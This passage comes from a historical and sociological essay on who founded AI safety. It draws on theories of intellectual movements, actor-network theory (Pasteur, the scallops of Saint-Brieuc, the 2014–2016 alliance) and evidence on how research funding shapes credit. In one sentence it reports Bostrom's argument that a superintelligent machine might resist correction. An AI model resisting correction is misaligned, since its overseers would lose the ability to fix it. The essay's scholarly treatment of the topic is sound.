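MIRI took an interest in this work. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), then MIRI's executive director, asked Frickel who might use the theory in practice. Frickel suggested academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. He thought new ideas were necessary, but that the ones that succeeded had champions who built alliances to support them.

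AI safety meets the last three conditions reasonably well, at least in its later years. Donors paid for full-time posts, while blogs, meetups and workshops kept members in long contact with possible recruits. "Concrete Problems" presented safety as preventing accidents in real systems, which machine learning engineers could accept without believing in an intelligence explosion.

Frickel and Gross's first condition does not fit the beginning of AI safety, because no eminent AI researcher helped to start the Singularity Institute. Their reasoning may still explain the exception. Dissent puts a career at risk, so it is easiest for people whose position is secure, but it is also easy for people who, like Yudkowsky, have no position to lose. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) describes another route in the theory, in which newcomers with different experience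 enter a field and find its accepted wisdom inadequate, as women and African-American scholars did in urban studies in the 1960s.

High-status dissent did arrive later, in May 2014, when Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists warned about advanced AI in a British newspaper. The Puerto Rico conference followed in January 2015, and the field began to grow rapidly at about that time. Eminent supporters may therefore matter more for winning acceptance than for starting a movement. But we should not read too much into one case, because Frickel and Gross say only that their conditions make success "more likely". Understanding Society objects that their account is a list of helpful conditions and hardly a general theory, since it says little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he too wanted more systematic comparisons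 between fields.

### Why students and outsiders did it

Ngo and Dai discussed why eminent founders were missing from AI safety in the forum thread that contains Ngo's list. Ngo had asked whether the people who joined the field after about 2015, himself included, could have founded it, and he suspected that most could not have. His most insightful conversations still tended to be with people who had been there from the start, and he thought Yudkowsky was still the person best able to make the public take the problem seriously.

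Dai asked why nobody founded the field until about 2000, even though Vinge had set out many of its central ideas in 1993. Dai found it more puzzling that nobody with credentials and connections did so, leaving the task to "a bunch of kids/students". Vinge was a professor of computer science, but as far as Dai knew, he never joined the early mailing lists. Dai inferred that founding the field must have required a very rare combination of circumstances.

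Ngo was not surprised, because he thought that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields. Older researchers, in his view, are more attached to existing ways of thinking and have more to lose. Dai replied that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory, decision theory, the theory of computation and algorithmic information theory, but granted that those fields were narrower and more mathematical. Some founders of these fields were young, however. Alan Turing was 24 when he published his paper on computable numbers, and Ralph Merkle was a student when he helped to invent public-key cryptography. Someone in the thread also objected that Gregory Chaitin was quite young when he co-invented algorithmic information theory. Neither Ngo nor Dai had a systematic sample, so the exchange cannot show whether founders are usually young.

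Ngo also thought that seven years was not a large gap, and a simple calculation supports him. If the probability that somebody would found the field in any given year was p, the probability of seven years without a founding would be (1 − p)^7. With p at 10 per cent, the average wait would be ten years, and the chance of a seven-year gap would be 48 per cent. With p at 30 per cent, the average wait would be about three years, and the chance would fall to 8 per cent. The gap after Vinge's essay therefore suggests that willing founders did not appear every three years or so, but it does not show that they were extraordinarily rare.

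The thirty years after Good's proposal are stronger evidence of rarity. If p were 10 per cent, the probability of a gap that long would be about 4 per cent. But p was surely lower in 1970 than in the 1990s, when computers were much faster and the internet let scattered enthusiasts find one another.

Dai's own history suggests another reason for the delay. After reading one of Vinge's novels as a student in 1994, Dai worried about an AI takeover but expected that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, and went into cryptography. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Each of n people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts pays a cost c. If they all reason alike and cannot coordinate, the probability that nobody acts is

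(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

In the volunteer's dilemma, when the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 6 per cent for two people and 21 per cent for ten. Having more people who understand a problem can make it less likely that anyone deals with it. On this view, the founders of AI safety may have differed from Vinge's other readers mainly in not assuming that somebody else would do it.

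The thread did not settle whether later entrants could have founded the field. Ngo offered several explanations for the apparent difference between generations. Early blogging may have brought people and ideas together in a way that nobody can repeat. Effective altruism, which became influential in AI safety, may have attracted a different kind of person. Or the world may be producing fewer potential founders. He also acknowledged that the difference might be an illusion, because anyone who founds a way of thinking will look brilliant to people who work within it.

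The last possibility is hard to exclude, because somebody who joined in 2018 could not have founded the field in 2000. Dai pointed out that creating a new approach within an existing field differs from creating the field, so failure at one is weak evidence about the other. Ngo's judgement may also reflect his view of where the field has gone. According to the LessWrong post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he later argued that a significant part of the alignment community had made potentially fatal strategic errors.

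In that later retrospective, Ngo called the early rationalist community a beacon of intellectual clarity. Dai disagreed, recalling that MIRI's plan for years had been to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Ngo thought Dai was probably exaggerating the plan, and that it would at least have failed gracefully, since the first step was to understand the theory. Their disagreement is a reason not to treat founding a field as proof of good judgement in general.

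### Was Yudkowsky indispensable?

The best argument that Yudkowsky was indispensable is that he kept doing things that no one else was obviously going to do. He worked on AI safety full-time when it offered no career, and stayed with it. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of blog posts that gave readers a shared vocabulary and a reason to meet. He also reached people through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that a university or foundation would have been very unlikely to commission in 2010. Ngo thinks it was much better than courting prestigious people as a way to recruit those who could think clearly about alignment.

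Many of Vinge's readers could have done some of this, but they did not, and that is what matters for Carlyle's argument. Ngo makes a similar point about the present, arguing that many people could in principle have written a milder version of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, but Yudkowsky was the one who wrote the book, with Soares.

The case against crediting Yudkowsky starts with the ideas, most of which others had already stated. Brian and Sabine Atkins co-founded MIRI, which did not begin with safety as its aim, and Hanson provided the first blog. Bostrom was worried about superintelligence while still a student or soon afterwards, and he founded FHI with money unconnected to Yudkowsky. The success of deep learning after 2012 would have made some computer scientists think about control in any case. Yudkowsky may even have discouraged a few. Holden Karnofsky recalled that many people he spoke to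 found MIRI's views "wacky" and "silly", and a researcher who cared about reputation might have avoided the subject for that reason, though nobody has measured how often this happened.

The two cases conflict less when we consider each contribution separately. The table gives a judgement of what would have happened if Yudkowsky had left the subject at the start of 2000.

| Contribution | Who else might have made it | Likely result without Yudkowsky |
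|---|---|---|
| Warning that superintelligence could be dangerous | Good, Vinge and Bostrom, among others | Happens anyway |
| A full-time organisation | Bostrom, who had an institute by 2005 | Delayed by some years |
| The rationalist community | Hanson, on a smaller scale | Mostly lost |
| Safety research by machine learning scientists | Russell, Amodei and others after 2012 | Happens anyway, perhaps later and with fewer recruits |

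The second row is the least certain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had known each other's work since the days of the Extropians list, so we cannot assume that Bostrom would have done the same things without Yudkowsky. FHI might also have stayed closer to its first subject, human enhancement, if nobody had been working on AI risk full time.

Bostrom, too, was probably harder to replace in some roles than in others. Without him Oxford would probably have had no FHI, since James Martin's gift could have paid for many other things. But the public warning by Russell and Hawking came out about two months before *Superintelligence*, so eminent scientists were already taking up the subject. Without the book, the subject would probably have gained recognition more slowly and from a narrower public. Neither founder seems to have been necessary for a field of AI safety to exist by now, but without them it would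 probably be younger and might be less preoccupied with superintelligence.

### When founders leave

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom left the university. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. AI safety continued to grow without either founding institution at the centre of its research.

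The field survived the loss of its first institutions, but they could still have been important earlier, because the effect of removing them depends on the date. By 2024 universities, companies and independent groups employed many people who could take over the work, including some who had trained at FHI, whereas in 2000 almost nobody could have done so. A field that survives such a loss has reached Mullins's last stage, and its founders may have helped it get there.

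These departures are also a poorer test than the deaths that Azoulay and colleagues studied. A fatal illness has little to do with the state of a scientist's subfield, but MIRI changed course because of what was happening in AI, and FHI closed after a long conflict with its faculty, so we cannot treat what happened next as the effect of their absence. It is also too early to say whether outsiders have taken the field in new directions as a result, and many of them had arrived well before 2024.

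Others likewise carried on the phage group's work, which Delbrück had organised, after he lost interest in phage in the early 1950s and began studying how a fungus responds to light. He still shared the 1969 Nobel Prize with Luria and Hershey for their discoveries about viruses.

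## Tracing how shared work came to be attributed to a few names

People who write histories, speeches and background paragraphs about AI safety decide whom to credit with founding it. The field has no equivalent of a Nobel committee, which has to choose whom to credit for a group's work because no more than three people can share a prize. The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour studied how such decisions about credit turn out, and from the early 1980s they developed the approach now called actor-network theory. They tried to trace everyone and everything that had to cooperate before an idea could spread, including animals and equipment, and they treated who got the credit as a separate question.

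### Pasteur and "Pasteur"

In *The Pasteurization of France*, Latour (1988) chose Louis Pasteur as a hard case because hardly anyone doubted that he had made medicine scientific by the power of his ideas. Latour took his model from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, in which battles depend on what thousands of soldiers do and historians later credit Napoleon. He read issues of the *Revue Scientifique*, a general science weekly, from 1870 to 1919, along with the Pasteur Institute's journal and a doctors' periodical, and noted whom each writer described as acting and what goals the writer attributed to them.

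In the early 1870s, contributors to the weekly wrote little about Pasteur. They worried about France's defeat by Prussia and the poor health of the French, and hygienists were already campaigning for drains, clean water and better housing. Their weakness was that they thought almost anything could cause disease, so they had to tackle everything at once. A hygiene congress in 1876 discussed gymnastics, lifesavers, women's work and how to encourage labourers to save.

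Latour put "Pasteur" in quotation marks when he meant the figure who received credit for what many others had done, rather than the man himself. Hygienists used the knowledge that microbes existed to decide where to concentrate their efforts. In 1884 a doctor called Fuchs, who did not cite Pasteur, reasoned that an eye infection in newborn babies must pass from the mother by way of the baby's eyelashes. Doctors could therefore stop it by putting disinfectant in the eyes, and in one German hospital the share of affected babies fell from 12.3 per cent to zero. Once surgeons accepted that microbes existed, they too worked out for themselves how to keep wounds clean. Vaccination also depended on farmers bringing their sheep and on the weakened bacteria protecting them.

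Contemporaries could credit discoveries to one person or to many, as it suited them. In an 1895 article on the diphtheria serum, the physiologist Charles Richet wrote that every discovery in bacteriology came directly from Pasteur, but he also described discovery as the work of many anonymous collaborators. Latour suspected that Richet mentioned the collaborators because he had given one of the first serum injections to a human being.

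### Recruiting allies and settling the credit

In *Science in Action*, Latour used cases like this to distinguish two mechanisms. The "primary mechanism" is the recruitment of allies, which makes a discovery work and spread, and the "secondary mechanism" is the later attribution of the result to some of them. The two conflict, because recruiting allies means compromising with as many people as possible, while claiming credit means keeping the number small. Pasteur, for example, had to follow the interests of farmers and doctors, then make it look as though they had followed him.

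The case of Joseph Lister, the surgeon known for antiseptic surgery, shows how credit can remain open to dispute. Lister got the idea from Pasteur's work on fermentation and said so. Other surgeons had made the same connection, and many colleagues worked for years before the method became routine. But Lister made the idea usable in an operating theatre, which Pasteur never did. The facts therefore fit both the claim that Lister did everything and the claim that he only developed what Pasteur had begun. In Latour's view, historians who study such a case act as expert witnesses but cannot settle it.

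Failure can also change who gets credit. If the anthrax vaccine had not worked on farms, Pasteur would have lost the farmers' support and become a mere precursor. By this standard, a forerunner is often someone whose allies gradually left, which describes Good quite well.

### Four steps in a French bay

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) described the recruiting process in four steps. He studied three marine biologists who returned from Japan in the early 1970s with a method for farming scallops. The Japanese gave the larvae something to attach to underwater, out of reach of predators. Scallop stocks in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc in Brittany were falling, but nobody knew whether the local species would attach itself the same way.

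- *Defining the problem.* The biologists argued that the fishermen's income, their colleagues' knowledge and the scallops' survival all depended on whether the larvae attached. Everyone would have to go through their research, which Callon called an "obligatory passage point".
- *Interesting others.* They put something between each ally and its rivals. Fine nets shielded the larvae from starfish and currents, and graphs of the declining stock held the attention of the fishermen's representatives.
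- *Enrolling them.* They negotiated roles. They moved the nets and changed the materials, and colleagues accepted their results on condition that they acknowledged earlier work predicting attachment. The biologists agreed, remarking drily that every real discovery seems to reveal precursors whom everyone had ignored.
- *Speaking for them.* By November 1974 three men in a lecture hall represented all the scallops in the bay, on the strength of about a hundred larvae, and all the fishermen, though they had dealt only with a few delegates.

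The alliance later broke down. The nets stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen took the scallops that the biologists had been protecting. Callon concluded that the right to speak for others can lapse at any time. He also claimed that his steps explain how a few people come to represent the many.

### AI safety from 2014 to 2016

AI safety went through a similar process in the two years after July 2014. Matching the events of those years to Callon's steps is an inference, and the steps overlap, as he said they usually do.

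In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the "control problem" as the problem of how the makers of a superintelligent machine could ensure that it did what they wanted. He argued that they would have to solve it in advance, since the machine might resist correction later. Anyone who hoped for cures or wealth from such a machine therefore had to deal with control first, which made the control problem an obligatory passage point. The earliest supporters were readers with money or an audience. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Burden et al. mention praise from Bill Gates. Bostrom became the spokesman for the danger they wanted people to take seriously.

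AI researchers were harder to interest, because newspapers tended to illustrate the subject with killer robots. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had started the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it held a meeting for researchers in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out. Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0* that the aim was to move the conversation "from worrying to working". Excluding the press served much the same purpose as Callon's nets, by keeping the researchers away from people who might have cast them as villains or alarmists. The founders of DeepMind came, as did academics such as Stuart Russell. Many of them wanted research they could do without predicting a catastrophe. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Vinge were also there, but the organisers set the agenda.

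An open letter and Musk's $10 million gift then gave people roles as endorsers, funder, grant recipients and spokesmen. The letter's signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with no mention of extinction or superintelligence. An accompanying list of priorities included employment, self-driving cars, computer security and control. These concessions made the letter easy to sign, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed it. When Musk announced his gift a few days later, he said that leading AI researchers had called safety important and that he agreed with them. He had been saying so since the summer, but he could now present himself as following the experts. Applicants for the money had to describe their work in the letter's terms, and 37 teams received grants. By then, Russell and Tegmark had become the main spokesmen.

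In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley spoke for machine learning engineers in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wanted problems that their colleagues could work on with existing methods, without having to discuss extreme scenarios. Their running example was an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or cover up a mess. This one robot represented a vast number of future machines, much as a hundred larvae had represented the scallops of Saint-Brieuc. The earlier steps contributed directly to the paper. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and Christiano had support from the grants programme that Musk had paid for.

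Some members also left this alliance. LeCun, for example, became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. He had agreed to make AI robust and beneficial, but that did not commit him to Bostrom's account of the problem.

The people who did most of the recruiting did not get the credit. None of the Future of Life Institute's five founders is on Ngo's list, although his cut-off of about 2015 may have counted against them. Burden et al. date the field's modern era from shortly after *Superintelligence* and write that attention to the book and to deep learning drew in talent and funding. One likely reason is that a book is easier to credit than a meeting. A book has one author and a date, and anyone can cite it, whereas the Puerto Rico conference had dozens of participants and no press reports.

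Like Lister's surgery, "Concrete Problems" is open to different readings. It lists FHI and MIRI among related efforts, under the "futurist" community, and describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than the paper's own. It does not present itself as an application of Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's ideas. But it cites both men and thanks people from both institutes, so Roytburg and Miller had some reason to link it to the two philosophers.

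### What the names showed and hid

The problem changed its name several times as new groups took it up, and each name pointed readers towards different earlier work. The judgements in the last two columns are inferences.

| Name | Main promoter | Earlier work it made visible | Earlier work it tended to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, from about 2001 | Yudkowsky | His own | Machine ethics; Bill Hibbard |
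| Control problem, 2014 | Bostrom | Good | Yudkowsky on what a machine should want |
| Value alignment, from 2014 | Russell | Wiener | Yudkowsky again |
| AI safety, widespread from about 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, funders | Safety engineering | Transhumanist mailing lists |

The term "Friendly AI" was associated with one organisation, the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute stated on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed machines that would care about human happiness in a 2002 book, but a reader who searched for "Friendly AI" would mostly have found Yudkowsky's work. The institute later moved away from its early vocabulary and sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University.

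Russell's phrase "value alignment" did the most to separate Yudkowsky's name from his subject. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a powerful AI should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought faster. Burden et al. explain that this was an attempt to settle which values such a system should have. Russell's phrase covers the same question, but he usually introduced it with Wiener's 1960 warning. Yudkowsky credited Russell with the phrase in an article on the website Arbital, where he also objected that "control problem" sounded adversarial. By the end of 2014, MIRI had put "aligning" in the title of its research agenda. MIRI gained a vocabulary that academics would use but somewhat weakened its claim to the idea, which is the trade-off Latour described.

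The field's new names also changed how people described its past. Burden et al. describe speculation before 2000 as thought about "the alignment problem", a name that hardly anyone used before 2014. The *Timeline of AI safety* starts with the legend of the Golem of Chełm, from around 1630 to 1650. Comparison with the present founders has also drawn attention to other writers. In 2013, for example, Jonah Sinick pointed out how much Wiener's article resembled Yudkowsky's thinking. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of superhuman AI at length in *Catastrophe* (2004), and MIRI found the book interesting partly because he had apparently not drawn on either Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

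"AI safety" is the broadest of the names. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued for "AI safety engineering" in 2011, but few people now connect the phrase with him. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls it a "boundary object", something that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. Safety included protection from discrimination and bias in the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, but mainly meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses in a 2024 California bill. Wang argues that the focus on humanity as a whole pushes aside people whom automated hiring and welfare systems already harm.

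A broad name for a field can also give its founders too much credit. If "AI safety" covers everything in the White House blueprint, then calling Yudkowsky and Bostrom its founders credits them with starting work on biased algorithms, though neither of them did that work.

### Objections and replies

In a 1991 review, the historian Simon Schaffer complained that Latour had taken the winner's side in his history of Pasteur. Latour has the microbes behave as Pasteur said they did, so he never has to explain why people believed Pasteur and not his opponents. Latour could answer that he gave more space to hygienists, surgeons and doctors than to Pasteur, and insisted that an idea spreads only if other people adopt it for their own reasons. But the objection does apply to the story of 2014 to 2016. Starting with *Superintelligence* makes later events look like its consequences. The AI researchers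 Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had already chaired a panel of leading colleagues on the long-term future of AI in 2009. Most of its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, though they wanted more research on keeping AI systems under human control. A history that began with the panel would present the Puerto Rico conference as the second such effort by established scientists and make Bostrom less central.

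Steven Shapin, another historian of science, argued in 1988 that Latour gave up too much by refusing to explain actions through people's interests. Callon answers that nobody knows these interests in advance, because people work out what they want during the dispute. He had studied a French plan for electric cars and asked whom one could have consulted to find out what the carmaker Renault wanted. That is fair for a company in the middle of a controversy, but it leaves a gap in the AI case. A signature doesn't show whether a researcher signed the letter out of conviction or because grants were coming, yet that motive might affect whether the researcher defended the field when it became unpopular.

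The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 to treating things as agents. They argued that a sociologist who reports what scallops did must either know about scallops or repeat what the biologists said. Repeating it gives scientists back the authority that sociologists had been questioning. Callon and Latour replied that they did not attribute intentions to shellfish. They wanted to study how people divide the credit for an event between humans and things, which they could not do if they settled the division beforehand.

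Superintelligent machines, the most important "thing" in AI safety, did not exist in 2014. In Callon's study, the scallops' failure to attach could prove the biologists wrong, but no machine's behavior could prove Bostrom wrong. His alliance was therefore less vulnerable to this kind of failure than the biologists' was, and its success is weaker evidence that he was right.

Susan Leigh Star, who had helped to introduce the idea of a boundary object, made the criticism most relevant to credit when she argued in 1991 that stories of recruitment tend to follow managers and entrepreneurs, and to overlook both the people who keep a network running and those whom it does not suit. Her example was a hamburger chain whose routine worked smoothly for everyone except customers who, like her, were allergic to onions. Histories of AI safety mention hardly any of the people who booked the hotel in Puerto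 Rico, administered the grants and ran the Singularity Institute's office. Latour acknowledged in 1999 that critics had often found the approach managerial and Machiavellian, but replied that it was only ever a method for learning from the people involved what they do and why. Callon and Latour seldom followed the administrators, though nothing in the method prevents it.

Historians had a more practical complaint. Schuster (1989), in *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, objected that Latour ignored the professional standards for historical accounts. Latour had admitted he was no historian, and compared his use of history to a brain scientist's use of a rat. An account of AI safety that relies on public letters and participants' memoirs has the same weakness, since private correspondence could show that people joined for quite different reasons.

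### Explanation or description

In *Politics of Explanation*, Latour describes the usual view that an account explains something only if one element in it covers several of the facts. The story of 2014 to 2016 mostly fails this test, because Musk, the AI researchers and the engineers each joined for their own reasons. The claim that Bostrom and Yudkowsky founded AI safety passes easily, because two names stand for dozens of people. Passing the test may be part of the claim's appeal, but it doesn't make the claim true.

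A simple version of actor-network theory would predict that whoever makes themselves indispensable gets the credit. The Future of Life Institute came close to being indispensable in 2015, when it ran the conference, published the letter and distributed the money, yet few people call Tegmark a founder of AI safety. Latour avoids this problem by allowing that the attribution of credit "might have no relation at all" to recruitment. But the theory can then fit any distribution of credit, since whoever has the credit must have won the contest for it.

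Latour thought it almost certain that English bacteriologists organised their laboratories as the French did, but only people in France attributed the whole transformation of public health to bacteriology and to one man. If he is right, the laboratory work alone cannot have determined who got the credit. The recent papers variously trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, to Wiener and to transhumanism, which also suggests that the work alone does not determine credit, although the papers differ on what the field includes as well.

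Letters and drafts from 2014 to 2016 could count against the separation of the two mechanisms if they showed that the conference organisers and signatories had acted mostly because of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that "Concrete Problems" was written mostly because of them too. The credit would then simply reflect the work. MIRI was already pairing the two men by 2013, which counts against the stronger claim that the alliance of 2014 to 2016 created the pairing. At most, the alliance introduced a much larger audience to an attribution that insiders already made. If that happened, machine learning papers that discuss the field's origins should name the two men more often after 2016 than before 2014.

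## Examining how donors affect who is credited

Donors paid for salaries, conferences and grants that drew people into AI safety. They rarely announce who founded a field, but their money can change who gets the credit in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| What the donor does | How it could affect credit | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses who survives | People with salaries go on writing and recruiting, while others leave and fade from memory | Equally promising people who missed a grant left more often and get less credit today |
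| Certifies the recipient | Journalists, officials and other donors take the grant as a sign of quality | Outsiders cite or fund the recipient more after the grant, although its work is no better |
| Names the field | The donor's label makes some earlier work look like the origin | Applicants adopt the label, and their accounts of the field's history change with it |
| Rewards a clear founding story | Organisations with a simple story raise more money and keep repeating it | Of two similar organisations, the one with the simpler story raises more |

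Whether the credit is fair depends partly on how donors helped Yudkowsky and Bostrom. If donors mainly kept them in work, the two men still did that work, even if others might have done as much with the same money. But if donors mainly certified them, some of the credit is for having been chosen.

### What a first grant leads to

The best evidence on survival and certification comes from the Netherlands, where one scheme has been the main source of money for young scientists since 2000. Its committees score proposals for an early-career grant of €250,000 and fund everyone above a cutoff. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants within two ranks above the cutoff with those within two ranks below it. The two groups had nearly identical scores, so any large difference in their later careers probably came from the grant.

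| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Four years after the competition, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, not counting the first grant, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the first grant had not led to measurably better work that could explain the extra money.

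Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied again. Among people who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44 per cent of the earlier winners succeeded (26 of 59), compared with 25 per cent of the earlier losers (10 of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won, closing 30 per cent of the gap. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the losers, about 18 per cent would have won, closing half of it. Certification could explain the rest, but the winners may also have had more time to write a good second proposal.

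A later replication gives certification less support. It covered 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of those funded won a later grant, against 18 per cent of those unfunded, a difference that could be due to chance. In a model of all the applications, funded researchers were more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not clearly score them higher. Cumulative advantage in research funding seems to depend largely on who keeps applying.

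Nobody has made this comparison for AI safety, and it would be difficult because most of the field's donors publish the grants they make but not the ones they refuse. The best opportunity may be the programme that Musk's 2015 gift paid for. Reviewers ranked about 300 applications and the Future of Life Institute funded 37 teams, so somebody with access to the scores could check what became of the teams that narrowly missed funding.

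### The donor that named molecular biology

Historians have argued for more than forty years about a donor's part in founding molecular biology. In the 1920s John D. Rockefeller's philanthropic boards preferred to give universities buildings and endowments. According to Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), their officers did not want to seem to dictate the course of science. The money was still highly concentrated, because the policy was to "make the peaks higher". Between 1923 and 1929 one board spent 98 per cent of its American funds for natural science at two institutions.

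Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He chose projects according to a plan to bring the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry into biology, and he looked for scientists to carry it out. Kohler calls this new role "a manager of science".

Weaver also named the field. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that he first called his programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology". CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* traces the term to his section of the Foundation's annual report for that year. The archive says scientists quickly took it up, but Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, dates its growing use as a label for researchers themselves to the decades after the Second World War. If Rheinberger is right, Weaver's 1930s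 grants became the beginning of molecular biology partly in retrospect, when a later generation adopted his name for the field.

Accounts differ on how much the Foundation did beyond naming the field. Kay (1993) argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that leading scientists and their patrons had deliberately steered biology towards a vision of science and society they already held. The biophysicist Robert Sinsheimer, who had spent twenty years at the California Institute of Technology, one of the main recipients of the Foundation's money, rejected this in a letter to Caltech's magazine. He wrote that molecular biology grew when it did because X-ray diffraction, electron microscopes and isotopes had become available, and he thought Kay's account demeaned the scientists. His letter is useful evidence of what researchers believed they were doing, but a donor can favour some projects over others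 even if the researchers it funds don't share its aims.

The historian Pnina Abir-Am had disputed the donor's claim on other grounds in 1982. García Deister (2011) summarises the dispute in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Abir-Am accepted that the Foundation had moved techniques from physics into biology, but denied that this made it important to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. By then governments had replaced private foundations as the main patrons. Four historians each published a reply. Kohler argued in a 1991 book that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines.

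García Deister adds a case that counts against the idea that the donor had a master plan. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off, which many histories treat as a founding achievement of molecular biology. But nobody had counted gene regulation among the great problems to solve. Jacob was studying viruses in the attic of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and Monod was studying enzymes on the ground floor. They realized they were working on the same problem when they noticed that their results looked alike. The Foundation had helped equip Monod's department, so it contributed to the discovery without planning it.

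Some of this disagreement is about when the field began. If it began when physicists and chemists entered biology in the 1930s, Weaver appears nearly everywhere in its early history. If it began with the structure of DNA in 1953, he had already proposed moving the Foundation's money elsewhere two years earlier. Rheinberger takes a middle position and credits the Foundation with a vital role in creating the conditions for the field.

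Donors and their admirers prefer a simpler account of how molecular biology began. *Turning risk appetite into impact*, a 2026 newsletter essay that urges AI philanthropists to imitate Weaver, says that he "bootstrapped" the field into existence. By its count, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes given for molecular biology by 1965 went to people whom the Foundation had funded, on average about two decades before the prize. The figure is impressive but needs a comparison, because the Foundation was among the largest supporters of academic biology before the war and so also funded many people who never won anything. A footnote adds that Weaver relied on Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, the organisers of the phage group, to recruit young scientists over many years.

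### Open Philanthropy's study of other fields

Open Philanthropy looked for precedents of this kind when it began to fund AI safety. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, chose fields partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. He knew that research well because he had run MIRI until 2015. He concluded that most of the obvious ways to grow a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, have been tried and often work. But fields differ greatly in how much they owe to wealthy donors. Such donors funded neoliberal economics for decades, while environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly on small gifts from many people.

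His most thorough case is bioethics. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Theologians, philosophers and others took up the subject with money from foundations and the federal government. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Early members of the Georgetown institute wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The book was already available when medical schools began to require ethics courses, as 84 per cent did by 1984, and its principles became the ones that students learned.

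Bioethics shows how donors can affect who is credited with founding a field without declaring anyone a founder. Its donors paid people to write full-time before there was much demand, so those people's books were available when teachers, courts and government commissions needed an authority. Muehlhauser thinks the funders "got lucky" in how large the effect was, and he warns that his account is oversimplified and might be substantially wrong.

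Money and publicity could also come too early. Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology appealed to the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who became hostile. These two cases make his sample less one-sided, but fields that received grants and then vanished would rarely have left enough histories for him to read.

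### Who paid for AI safety

AI safety's first donors were individuals. Brian and Sabine Atkins provided much of the Singularity Institute's initial funding. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began supporting it in 2006 by matching other people's gifts. According to MIRI's list of its largest contributors, his foundation has given about $1.6 million in total. Jaan Tallinn helped sponsor a matching drive in the winter of 2010 to 2011. He then co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and later supplied most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to AI safety. FHI depended mainly on the Oxford school that James Martin had endowed.

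For later years, the most detailed public record is the July 2026 dataset of events and grants, in which money and attention concentrate around a few names. It covers 2005 to June 2026 and contains 323 events, 129 organisations and other participants, and 18 research directions. Each event has a date, a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence in it. A separate part counts preprints by keyword as a rough measure of researchers' attention.

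Its annual figures for Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety show how quickly the scale changed:

| Year | Open Philanthropy, technical safety |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million |
| 2021 (peak) | $81.7 million |

A single $30 million grant to OpenAI accounted for most of the rise in 2017. Without it, the total would have been $13.2 million, still twice the previous year's. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reorganised into 13 funds that take money from several donors.

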